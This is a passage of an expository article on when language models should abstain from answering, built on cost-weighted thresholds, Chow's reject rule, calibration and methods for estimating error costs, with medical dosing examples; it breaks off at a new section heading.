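# When a language model should abstain if errors cost far more than silence

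## What does it mean for a language model to abstain?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer whether or not that answer is right, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers call these smooth but wrong answers hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to let the model decline to answer when it may be wrong, which is usually called abstention. The model might reply "I don't know" or ask for a missing detail, for example. How often a model should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much worse an error is than silence.

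Suppose a clinician asks an assistant for the maximum safe dose of a local anesthetic for a particular patient. The clinician could work it out with a calculator and a reference table, so a correct answer saves a few minutes. If the assistant's figure is too high and the clinician acts on it, it can cause seizures and cardiovascular collapse. If the assistant declines to answer, the clinician uses the reference table instead.

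Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, put ten such cases to three chatbots in June 2024. They compared the replies with a set of rules that caps the weight used to calculate the dose and lowers the limit for factors such as old age, pregnancy or failing kidneys. ChatGPT gave a figure every time and exceeded the safe limit in nine of the ten cases. In one case the limit was 40 mg of lidocaine, and both ChatGPT and Copilot proposed 270 mg. Gemini offered a dose range in only three cases and otherwise recommended consulting a professional. Those models are long out of date, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones, but any assistant asked such a question must still choose whether to give a dose.

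On a single scale of outcomes, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −λ, and an abstention −a. The penalty ratio λ is the harm from an error divided by the value of a correct answer, and a is whatever the user loses when the model declines. If a clinician would give up the time saved by a hundred right answers to avoid one wrong one, λ is 100. That is probably too low for an anesthetic overdose, because a hundred savings of five minutes add up to about eight hours, and a cardiac arrest is much worse than losing eight hours. The loss a is close to zero when the reference table is at hand, and larger when a patient is waiting in pain and nobody else can calculate the dose. Suppan and colleagues remarked that Gemini's caution, though in line with safety principles, made it less useful for computing doses.

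Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the same scale, with abstention at zero, and stress that the penalty depends on the setting. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI, where most of them worked, specifies only a ranking, in which a correct answer beats no answer and no answer beats a wrong one. In the symbols above, this ranking requires only that λ be greater than a, so λ could be 2 or 2,000.

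The remaining symbol is p, the probability that the answer is correct. It applies to a single question, so one model can have very different values of p for two questions about the same drug. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, which used data from real geriatric patients, the chatbots' advice got worse as kidney function declined and the number of medications grew. These patients also have the smallest safety margin, so a low p and a high λ can easily occur together.

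### Reasons to withhold an answer

An assistant might decline the dose question because it has not learned the answer. The limit for this drug in this kind of patient may be recorded somewhere but appear rarely in the model's training text.

A model might also abstain because the question cannot be answered as it stands. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test questions on which models should abstain, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out, so the best reply asks for it. The paper distinguishes six situations in which a model should abstain: the question lacks necessary context, nobody has an answer to it, it rests on a false premise, its answer may have changed since the model's training, it asks for a personal opinion, or its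 intent is unclear. The paper counts any reply that doesn't answer directly as an abstention, including caveats and partial answers as well as "I don't know".

Finally, the assistant might decline because the answer would do harm, for instance if the person asking wants to poison someone. The model may know the figure well, but here a high p is no reason to answer and, if anything, makes answering more harmful.

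The literature disagrees on whether one word should cover all of this. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and groups the reasons for it under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Kirichenko and colleagues separate refusals based on policy, safety or copyright from the failures of knowledge they study. The narrower usage suits a question about the consequences of errors, because whether to answer a harmful request depends on how the answer would be used, not on p. Below, abstention means declining because the answer may be wrong, whether the gap is in the model's knowledge or in the question, and refusal means declining for fear of harm.

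Even within the narrower meaning, one number may not capture everything. If the patient's weight is missing, any specific dose is probably wrong, so p ought to be low. But a model can assume a typical adult, do the arithmetic correctly and assign the dose high confidence. Wen and colleagues argue more generally that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable.

### From the reject option to coverage and selective risk

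The idea of a machine that declines to answer is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters, some of them degraded by worn type or electrical noise. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), he treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory, in which the designer weights the consequences of each decision in advance and then minimizes the expected loss. He also considered fixing how many characters the machine may reject and minimizing the errors among the rest. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the best rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

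Machine-learning researchers came to call this the reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two situations in which it is needed. In ambiguity rejection, the system cannot determine the right answer from the input, sometimes because the input lacks a relevant feature, such as the dog's weight. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, as with a drug approved last month. More training data would help with the question about the new drug but not with the one that omits the dog's weight.

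A character reader picks from a fixed alphabet, with rejection as an extra option, whereas a language model writes free text, which can include "I don't know". A language model can therefore be made to abstain in two ways, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Developers can train the model to write the abstention, or they can let it always produce an answer and have a separate component withhold that answer when an estimate of its reliability is too low. Selective prediction means answering only the inputs for which such an estimate is high enough.

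Two numbers describe the result, wherever the decision to abstain is made. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 dose questions and gets 3 of those wrong. Its coverage is 60%, and its selective risk is 3 out of 60, or 5%. (Dividing the errors by all 100 questions would give 3%, but any system can lower that figure by abstaining more.) On the scale above, the assistant scores 57 − 3λ − 40a. With a at 0 and λ at 10, its score is 27. With λ at 100, its score is −243, and the clinic would have been better off with an assistant that never answered, which would score 0.

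Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, need to be considered together. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Counted over all questions, the first model makes far fewer errors (0.05% against 8%) but also gives far fewer correct answers (4.95% against 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison measures the risk of both models at the same coverage.

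Low coverage does not guarantee low risk, either. Withholding answers at random leaves selective risk unchanged, on average. In the anesthetic test, Gemini's coverage was 30%, yet two of its three dose ranges were too high. Three answers are too few to judge Gemini, but frequent abstention combined with a high error rate in the remaining answers is a pattern to look out for.

### Calibration and discrimination

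To abstain on the right questions, a system needs some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. Any number that provides this is a confidence signal. It might be the probability the model assigns to its own words, a percentage it states when asked, or the agreement between several answers to the same question.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid. A weak requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter requirement is that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other figure.

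Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC AUC. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) define it in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

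Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about drug doses and gets 80 right. If it attaches "80% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its right and wrong answers carry the same confidence. If a clinic sets a minimum confidence above 80%, it gets no answers, and any lower minimum lets through all 100, including the 20 errors.

Suppose instead that the assistant attaches "99% sure" to each of the 80 correct answers and "98% sure" to each of the 20 wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect because every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, but its calibration is very poor because none of the answers marked 98% is right. A clinic that trusts these figures and accepts answers marked at least 95% receives all 20 errors. If it had studied the assistant's record, it could have set the threshold at 98.5% and received none.

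Wrong numbers are a less serious defect than a bad ranking. If the ranking is good, a few hundred graded answers can be used to estimate how likely an answer with a given score is to be correct. Terven and colleagues did this for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by fitting a simple curve to its scores on 500 questions. This kind of correction stretches or shifts the scale, but it cannot separate two answers that received the same score.

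Real models can attempt about the right share of questions but misjudge which ones they can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8% of the set, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Choosing to solve every problem would have been more accurate, at 81.8%.

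### How training shapes the choice

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage affects both what it gets right and whether it declines.

In pretraining, a language model processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters to give a high probability to each next token, which is a word or part of one. Kalai and colleagues show in a 2025 preprint that this objective pushes the model toward a weak form of calibration, because if its probabilities were too high across a whole class of texts, scaling them down would improve its training score. The same objective also produces errors. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes and many examples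 of people saying "I don't know". The maximum dose of a common anesthetic for a healthy adult is more like spelling, because so many pages repeat it. The maximum dose of an unusual mixture for a patient with liver failure may be more like a birthday.

In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. The language model thus learns indirectly to produce what people tended to prefer. RLHF can favor correct responses, since a rater who checks a dose can prefer the right one, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reduced hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore goes too far in stating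 that RLHF rewards confident responses regardless of correctness. *User Beware*, a case series on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, makes the more careful claim that RLHF puts fluency and perceived helpfulness ahead of numerical correctness. A rater who cannot check a dose has little else to judge by. RLHF may also worsen calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, an earlier model, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

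Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with an automatic check. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. This rewards correctness more directly than human preference does, but whether the model learns to abstain depends heavily on the score for an abstention. When Zhang and colleagues trained models purely for accuracy, they gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that scoring, as Terven and colleagues note, any chance of being correct makes guessing better than leaving the question unanswered. A guess with a 1% chance of being right, for example, has an expected score of −0.98, compared with −1 for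 abstaining. The same program could instead give 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error.

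## How confident should a model be before it answers?

A model that answers gains 1 if it is right, which has probability p, and loses λ if it is wrong. Answering therefore scores p − (1 − p)λ on average, while abstaining scores −a. Suppose λ is 100, a is 0, and an assistant is 95% likely to be right about a dose. Answering would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 on average, so the assistant should abstain. If it were 99.5% likely to be right, answering would score 0.995 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495, so it should answer.

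To find the break-even point, start from the condition that answering is worth more than abstaining:

p − (1 − p)λ > −a

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ − a, and dividing by 1 + λ gives the rule:

p > (λ − a) / (1 + λ)

A model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the answer threshold, t. If abstaining carries no penalty and an error is λ times as bad as a correct answer is good, then t = λ/(1 + λ). Rearranging gives λ = t/(1 − t), so requiring 95% confidence means treating an error as 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

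| Penalty ratio λ | t when a = 0 | t when a = 1 | t when a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | always answer | always answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | always answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | always answer |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

A model should answer when its chance of error is below (1 + a)/(1 + λ), where a is the penalty for abstaining and λ is the penalty for an error, both measured in units of the benefit of a correct answer. If λ is 99, the limit is 1% when abstaining carries no penalty, 2% when a is 1, and 11% when a is 10. Once a is as large as λ, silence is at least as bad as an error, so the model should always answer.

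The threshold applies to each answer, not to average accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) shows that a model which knows p and follows the rule gets at least a share t of its answers right, since every answer it gives has a probability above t. But a model can also reach that share without following the rule. Suppose λ is 99, so the threshold is 99%, and an assistant gives 50 answers with a p of 0.999 and 50 with a p of 0.985. On average 99.2% of them are right, which is above the threshold. But the first 50 answers are worth 45 in total and the second 50 are worth −25, so the assistant should have given only the first 50.

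### Chow's rule and Elkan's cost matrix

Chow's rule for character readers is the same rule on a different scale. The penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for an error, and some amount c in between for a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal rule, which is to reject an input if its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less, and otherwise to choose that class. If c is 0.1 and a smudged character is an O with probability 0.85 and a Q with probability 0.15, the machine should reject it, because 0.85 is below 0.9.

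The ratio that connects the two scales is the extra cost of rejecting rather than being correct, divided by the extra cost of being wrong rather than correct (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*). In the symbols used here, c = (1 + a)/(1 + λ), so 1 − c = (λ − a)/(1 + λ), which is the threshold derived above. If abstaining carries no penalty (a = 0), a λ of 99 corresponds to a c of 0.01. Charoenphakdee and colleagues, like most of the literature, assume that c is below 0.5, so a system with less than an even chance of being right always does better to reject. When a = 0, this assumption means that λ is above 1.

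They also point out that Chow's rule does not require an exact probability. If c is 0.2, a system only has to know whether its best guess is more than 80% likely to be right, so the difference between 88% and 96% doesn't affect the decision. When λ is 99, though, the system has to know whether that probability is above 99%, and an estimate accurate to within five points is too imprecise.

The change of scale is harmless because of a more general result in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Consider a table of costs with a row for each possible decision and a column for each possible truth. Multiplying every entry by the same positive number only changes the unit, for example from minutes to dollars, and adding the same number to every entry only moves the baseline. Neither changes which decision is best, so only the ratios of the differences between costs matter.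 With two decisions and two possible truths, the threshold summarizes everything in the table that affects the choice.

The baseline must be the same for every entry, and Elkan shows how easy this is to get wrong. The cost table supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns 0 to refusing a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one (the lost profit), 5 to accepting a bad one and 0 to accepting a good one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two refusal entries should be equal.

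The corresponding mistake with a language model is to subtract 1 point for abstaining whenever the withheld answer would have been right, on the grounds that the user missed out on it. This counts the same benefit twice, because a correct answer already earns 1 point. It lowers the threshold from λ/(1 + λ) to λ/(2 + λ). When λ is 99, the threshold falls from 99% to 98.0%, which allows almost twice the acceptable chance of error.

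### Three equivalent ways to score answers

Researchers write the scores for correct answers, errors and abstentions in several ways. At a threshold of 0.9, three common versions are:

| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Advantage of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | −9 | 0 | 10(p − 0.9) |
| Abstention credit | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | p − 0.9 |
| Bounded penalty | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | p − 0.9 |

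Subtracting 0.9 from every score in the second row gives the third, and multiplying the third by 10 gives the first. By Elkan's result, answering therefore becomes worthwhile at the same confidence under all three. For a general threshold t, the rows are (1, −λ, 0), (1, 0, t) and (1 − t, −t, 0), with scores in the order of the columns. Kalai and colleagues prefer the abstention credit because it is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Terven and colleagues use the bounded penalty, under which the expected score for answering is p − t.

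The schemes can give very different impressions of the same performance. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, writes the conversion as R = t + (1 − t)U, where t is the threshold, U is the average score with an error penalty and R is the average score with an abstention credit. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a model answers every question and gets 90% right. With the error penalty it scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9, which looks disastrous. With the abstention credit it scores 0.90, which looks respectable even though a model that never answers scores 0.99 and a perfect model scores 1. Scores with an abstention credit are therefore hard to interpret at high thresholds without the score for constant silence beside them.

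He and colleagues explain that very large penalties can dominate the updates to a model during training. They show that developers can shrink all three scores by a factor that depends on t without changing when answering becomes worthwhile.

Under any scheme a developer states, raising the threshold should never lead a model to answer more questions if its confidence in each answer stays the same. Anyone can check this without knowing p. Moon adds that the model should never decline a particular question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one.

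### What a wrong decision costs

Answering is worth p − (1 − p)λ + a more than abstaining, and this difference equals (1 + λ)(p − t). A model that answers when p is below t loses this amount on average, and a model that abstains when p is above t forgoes it. In both cases the loss is

(1 + λ) × |p − t|

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive this formula for the case where abstaining carries no penalty, and call the loss "regret". Regret is a loss in expected value, so it doesn't depend on whether a particular answer turns out to be right. An assistant that answers with a p of 0.995 when λ is 99 has made the right decision, even in the one case in 200 where the answer is wrong.

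The loss grows with λ because each percentage point of p changes the expected score more when errors carry a larger penalty. An assistant that answers when p is five points below the threshold loses, on average, 0.5 if λ is 9, 5 if λ is 99 and 50 if λ is 999.

When errors are heavily penalized, overestimating p is much more dangerous than underestimating it, because far more of the range of p lies below a high threshold than above it. At a λ of 99 with no penalty for abstaining, a model that stays silent when it is certain to be right loses 1, the most it can lose by abstaining needlessly. A model that answers at a p of 0.5 loses 49 on average.

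### When some errors are worse than others

With a single λ, all wrong answers count as equally harmful. Suppose someone describes a symptom to a triage assistant, which can call the symptom harmless, send the person to hospital, or decline to judge and refer them to a doctor. The symptom is harmless with probability 0.9. Calling a serious symptom harmless does 99 units of harm, sending someone to hospital unnecessarily does 1, and a referral does 2 whether or not the symptom is serious. A correct judgment does no harm.

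| Reply | Cost if harmless | Cost if serious | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's harmless" | 0 | 99 | 9.9 |
| "Go to hospital" | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Referral to a doctor | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The best reply is "go to hospital", although it is probably wrong. An assistant that considered only its most likely answer would make the referral because that answer has a 10% chance of being a very serious error, but the referral has more than twice the cost of the best reply. Elkan makes the same point with a large credit card payment, which a bank may reasonably block even if it is most likely legitimate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule that a model should abstain when the prediction with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable one, still has a higher expected cost than rejecting.

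In this example the assistant should never refer anyone, because a referral always costs 2 and going to hospital costs at most 1. If a referral cost 0.5, the assistant should say "go to hospital" when the chance that the symptom is harmless is below 50%, refer the person when it is between 50% and about 99.5%, and say "it's harmless" above that. Guan and colleagues use two such thresholds for two-class systems whose errors have different costs. A single minimum confidence for both answers would be too strict for "go to hospital" or too lax for "it's harmless".

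If the assistant is unsure whether a patient's limit for an anesthetic is 200 mg or 300 mg, it can say that up to 200 mg is safe on either calculation. The clinician may then use less than the patient could tolerate, but that is usually a smaller problem than an overdose.

Numerical answers also differ in how wrong they are, and a dose 5 mg above the limit is less dangerous than one 230 mg above it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, derive a rule for abstaining when the penalty for an error is its square. The best estimate is then the average of the possible values, and the system should abstain when their variance exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If abstaining is as bad as being 15 mg out, that penalty is 225. An assistant whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 mg (a variance of 100) should answer, and one with a standard deviation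 of 20 mg (a variance of 400) should abstain. Squared error penalizes an overdose and an underdose of the same size equally, so a real dosing tool would need different penalties for the two.

### When the cost of an error varies or is unknown

Two cases with the same probabilities can require different decisions because more is at stake in one of them. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Blocking a fraud is worth $20, and blocking a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if it is at least 84.5% likely to be legitimate, but a $10,000 payment only if it is at least 97.9% likely. Elkan (2001) reports in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, from work with Bianca Zadrozny, that the costs of new cases are often as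 unknown as their probabilities, and a system has to estimate both.

If the cost of an error is uncertain, λ should be the expected cost given that the answer is wrong. When severity is independent of whether the model errs, this is the average cost. Suppose an error would do no harm in 99% of cases but would cost 10,000 in the rest. The expected cost is 100, so the threshold is about 99%. Calculating a threshold for each case and averaging them would be a mistake, because the thresholds are 0% and 99.99%, and their weighted average is only about 1%.

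Errors are often more common in the serious cases, though. In the study of geriatric patients described earlier, the chatbots' dosing advice was worst for patients with the weakest kidneys. Suppose that 90% of the questions an assistant receives are about robust patients, for whom an error does 10 units of harm and the assistant is wrong 1% of the time. The other 10% are about frail patients, for whom an error does 500 units of harm and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. If the assistant cannot tell which kind of patient a question is about, its probability of being right, p, is 98.6% for every question.

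The assistant should abstain, because answering has an expected value of −1.6 per question. Frail patients account for 10% of questions but 5 of every 14 errors, so the expected penalty for a wrong answer is 185 and the confidence threshold for answering is 99.5%. Averaging the penalty over all questions instead gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 500 = 59 and a threshold of 98.3%, which would wrongly suggest that the assistant should answer.

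Asking about the patient's condition would help a lot here. The assistant should answer for robust patients, where p is 99% and the threshold is about 91%, but not for frail patients, where p is 95% and the threshold is 99.8%. If asking had little downside, separating the two groups would gain the assistant an average of 0.8 per question, compared with 0 if it never answered.

### Where the assumptions fail

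The rule assumes that p is known. Chow's rule is optimal only with the exact probabilities, which Guan and colleagues say nobody has in practice. Terven and colleagues likewise note that a scoring rule creates an incentive to abstain but doesn't provide the probability that the model is right. Wang and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, show how badly the rule can do when p is wrong. At penalties of 10 or more, the average confidence stated by a version of Qwen3-Next was 93.5%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 82 points on average. Applying the threshold to that confidence raised the model's average score, divided by 1 + λ, from −0.79 to −0.37, which is still below the 0 it would have scored by never answering.

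The same model had the lowest regret of the ten that Wang and colleagues tested. They calculate regret from the model's stated confidence, so a model that is wrongly sure of everything appears to decide well. When a score ranks answers well but its values are wrong, Elkan also recommends finding the cutoff from data.

Assuming that costs are known is hardly more realistic. Perello Nieto, in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, says Elkan's basic framework assumes, among other things, that a cost depends only on the prediction and the truth. For a chatbot, it also depends on who is asking. If the chatbot gives a wrong dose, a pharmacology student may lose a mark, but a nurse may inject a patient with it. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, it has to use one threshold for both, which will be too strict for the student or too lenient for the nurse. Developers can try to estimate λ from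 the context, or they can set a maximum error rate without specifying a cost.

The rule is also risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. Suppose λ is 10,000 and an assistant is right 99.995% of the time, just above the threshold of 99.99%. Over 10,000 questions its expected total score is about 5,000, but if its errors are independent, it also has a 39% chance of making at least one. A small clinic that would have to close after a single such error might sensibly refuse that risk. It could raise λ to reflect how much worse closure is than the harm to one patient. That is enough for a single decision but may not be for many, because the clinic can close only once and later errors can't repeat that loss.

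That last difficulty arises partly because decisions don't always stand alone. This matters even more when a model's answers feed into one another. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. If λ is 9, every step clears the 90% threshold, but the task as a whole does not. When one wrong step spoils the result, the agent should apply the threshold to p for the whole task, which can be much lower than p for any single step.

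## How can the cost of an error be estimated?

A clinic needs a value for λ before it can use the threshold λ/(1+λ), but people have trouble giving one when asked directly. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people whether it was worse to miss a cancer or to raise a false alarm. All ten knew which was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse.

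Researchers have tried several ways to estimate how much more harmful an error is than silence. They add up the consequences of an error, infer the relative harm from people's past decisions, offer people choices that reveal it, or have judges compare errors by severity. Much of the work comes from medicine, where a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The same mathematics applies to deciding whether to give an answer that may be wrong.

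### Adding up the consequences

Suppose a clinician misses one in ten of the wrong anesthetic doses an assistant suggests, one in fifty of the patients who receive them has a serious reaction, and a serious reaction is as bad as losing 5,000 hours of work. On average, a wrong answer is then as bad as losing 0.1 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 10 hours. If a right answer saves five minutes, λ, the ratio of the two, is 120. In a busier clinic that misses half of the wrong doses, λ is 600 for the same question, so it depends on the safeguards around the assistant as well as on the drug.

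In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this kind of accounting into a rule for treatment. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) explains the rule using the costs of four outcomes: treating a sick patient, treating a healthy one, leaving a sick patient untreated and leaving a healthy one untreated. Let r be the extra cost of wrongly withholding treatment divided by the extra cost of wrongly giving it. Treating and waiting have the same expected cost when the probability of disease is 1/(1 + r), and above that the doctor should treat. Replacing "treat" with "answer", "sick" with "the answer is right" and, when abstaining is free, r with 1/λ gives the answer threshold.

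Nixon and colleagues think doctors rarely use the rule because they would first have to assign a value to all four outcomes. Many people won't state these values in money, the obvious unit. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 122 patients and medical staff what they would pay for a bowel scan that found more cancers with no extra false alarms. The quarter who named no price tended to value detection more highly in the rest of the study, so an average of the prices given would be too low.

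Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability of disease, p, and asking how bad one error would have to be relative to the other. Treatment is worthwhile only if wrongly withholding it is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as wrongly giving it. For example, a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues judged that it wasn't, without having to quantify the harm of antibiotic resistance. Similarly, an assistant that is 95% sure of a dose should abstain if a wrong dose is more than 19 times as bad as a right one is good. That is easy to judge for an anesthetic, but at 99.9% confidence the threshold rises to 999 times, and the judgment is hard again.

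A group can also divide up the harm directly. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023), postgraduate students with experience in healthcare listed the harms of needlessly treating a tuberculosis patient for drug resistance and the harms of failing to treat it, then shared out 100 points among them. The share that went to needless treatment is the threshold. Three groups arrived at between 50% and 53%, and a fourth moved from 61% to 52% when it repeated the exercise. For a decision about HIV drugs, however, two groups arrived at 24% and 46%. The first considered a wrongly delayed switch three times as bad as a needless one, and the second only slightly worse. A hundred points are also too coarse for extreme ratios, since a λ of 999 would leave one side with a tenth of a point.

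Decision curve analysis uses a range of ratios instead of a single one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For any threshold t, the net benefit of a test is the share of patients it correctly flags minus t/(1 − t) times the share it wrongly flags. The analyst calculates this for many thresholds and plots the result. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, propose labeling the horizontal axis "preference", because each point on it represents a different view of how bad one error is relative to the other.

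The same plot works for language models, with λ in place of t/(1 − t). Suppose one assistant gets 860 of 1,000 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines the rest. A more cautious one gets 595 right and 5 wrong. Their scores are 860 − 40λ and 595 − 5λ. The first assistant scores higher if λ is below about 7.6, and the second if λ is above that. Above 119, declining every question is better than using either assistant. A clinic that is sure its λ is between 10 and 100 can therefore choose the cautious assistant without a more precise estimate. It still has to decide which range is plausible. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, plots a wide range but interprets only the part in which a missed malignancy counts between 2.3 and 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral.

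### Inferring costs from decisions

People who can't say how many times worse one error is than another still make decisions that depend on that ratio. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study how an observer can infer the ratio from those decisions, a problem called inverse decision theory. In their running example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. They scale the costs so that treating needlessly costs c and missing a heart attack costs 1 − c. A doctor who minimizes expected cost treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If she sends home everyone whose risk is 8% or less and treats everyone whose risk is 11% or more, then c is between 0.08 and 0.11, which means she considers a missed heart attack between 8 and 11.5 times as bad as needless treatment.

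This works only because the doctor is uncertain. If a perfect test told her who was having a heart attack, she would treat only those patients, and so would every other doctor, however they weighed the two errors. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty, no method can reliably recover c, no matter how many decisions it uses. Similarly, a clinician deciding whether to rely on an assistant's figure or look it up reveals λ only in doubtful cases. For that decision, c is the answer threshold.

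The number of decisions needed follows from a short argument. To find c to within ε, it is enough to see one decision in the window of width ε just below c and another in the window just above it. Let p_c be the density of cases near c, so that a new case falls into each window with probability at least p_c ε. The chance that m cases all miss a given window is at most e^(−m p_c ε). With two windows, the chance of failure is no more than δ once

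m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a 5% chance of failure, ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. If cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05.

That precision is not enough when λ is 99. Even an error of 0.005 in the threshold leaves λ anywhere between 66 and 199. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes about 740 decisions, or 7,400 if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common.

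The observer must also know the probabilities, and the doctor must act on the same ones. Nixon and colleagues discuss a survey in which 553 medical practitioners widely overestimated the chance of disease. Suppose a doctor considers a missed case and an unnecessary treatment equally bad, so she begins treating when she thinks the risk of disease is 50%. If the true risk at that point is 10%, an observer who works from the true risk will conclude that she considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

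Laidlaw and Russell's method can allow for some mistakes, such as those of a hurried doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. The formula above still applies, with adjusted probabilities, if the observer knows what the doctor ignores. Otherwise, the number of decisions the observer needs to see can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The method doesn't cover people who don't decide by expected cost at all, which is common.

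People's decisions can also differ from their stated values. Jacobs and colleagues gave some of their students descriptions of tuberculosis patients and asked whom they would treat for drug resistance. The students chose treatment once the probability of resistance reached about 36%, well below the threshold of roughly 50% they had reached by sharing out points. Their decisions implied that a missed case was 1.8 times as bad as a needless treatment, while their points implied that the two were about equally bad. Neither figure is clearly right, since doctors' decisions may reflect habit or an official guideline, and a discussion may give too much weight to harms that are easy to list.

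### Asking people to choose

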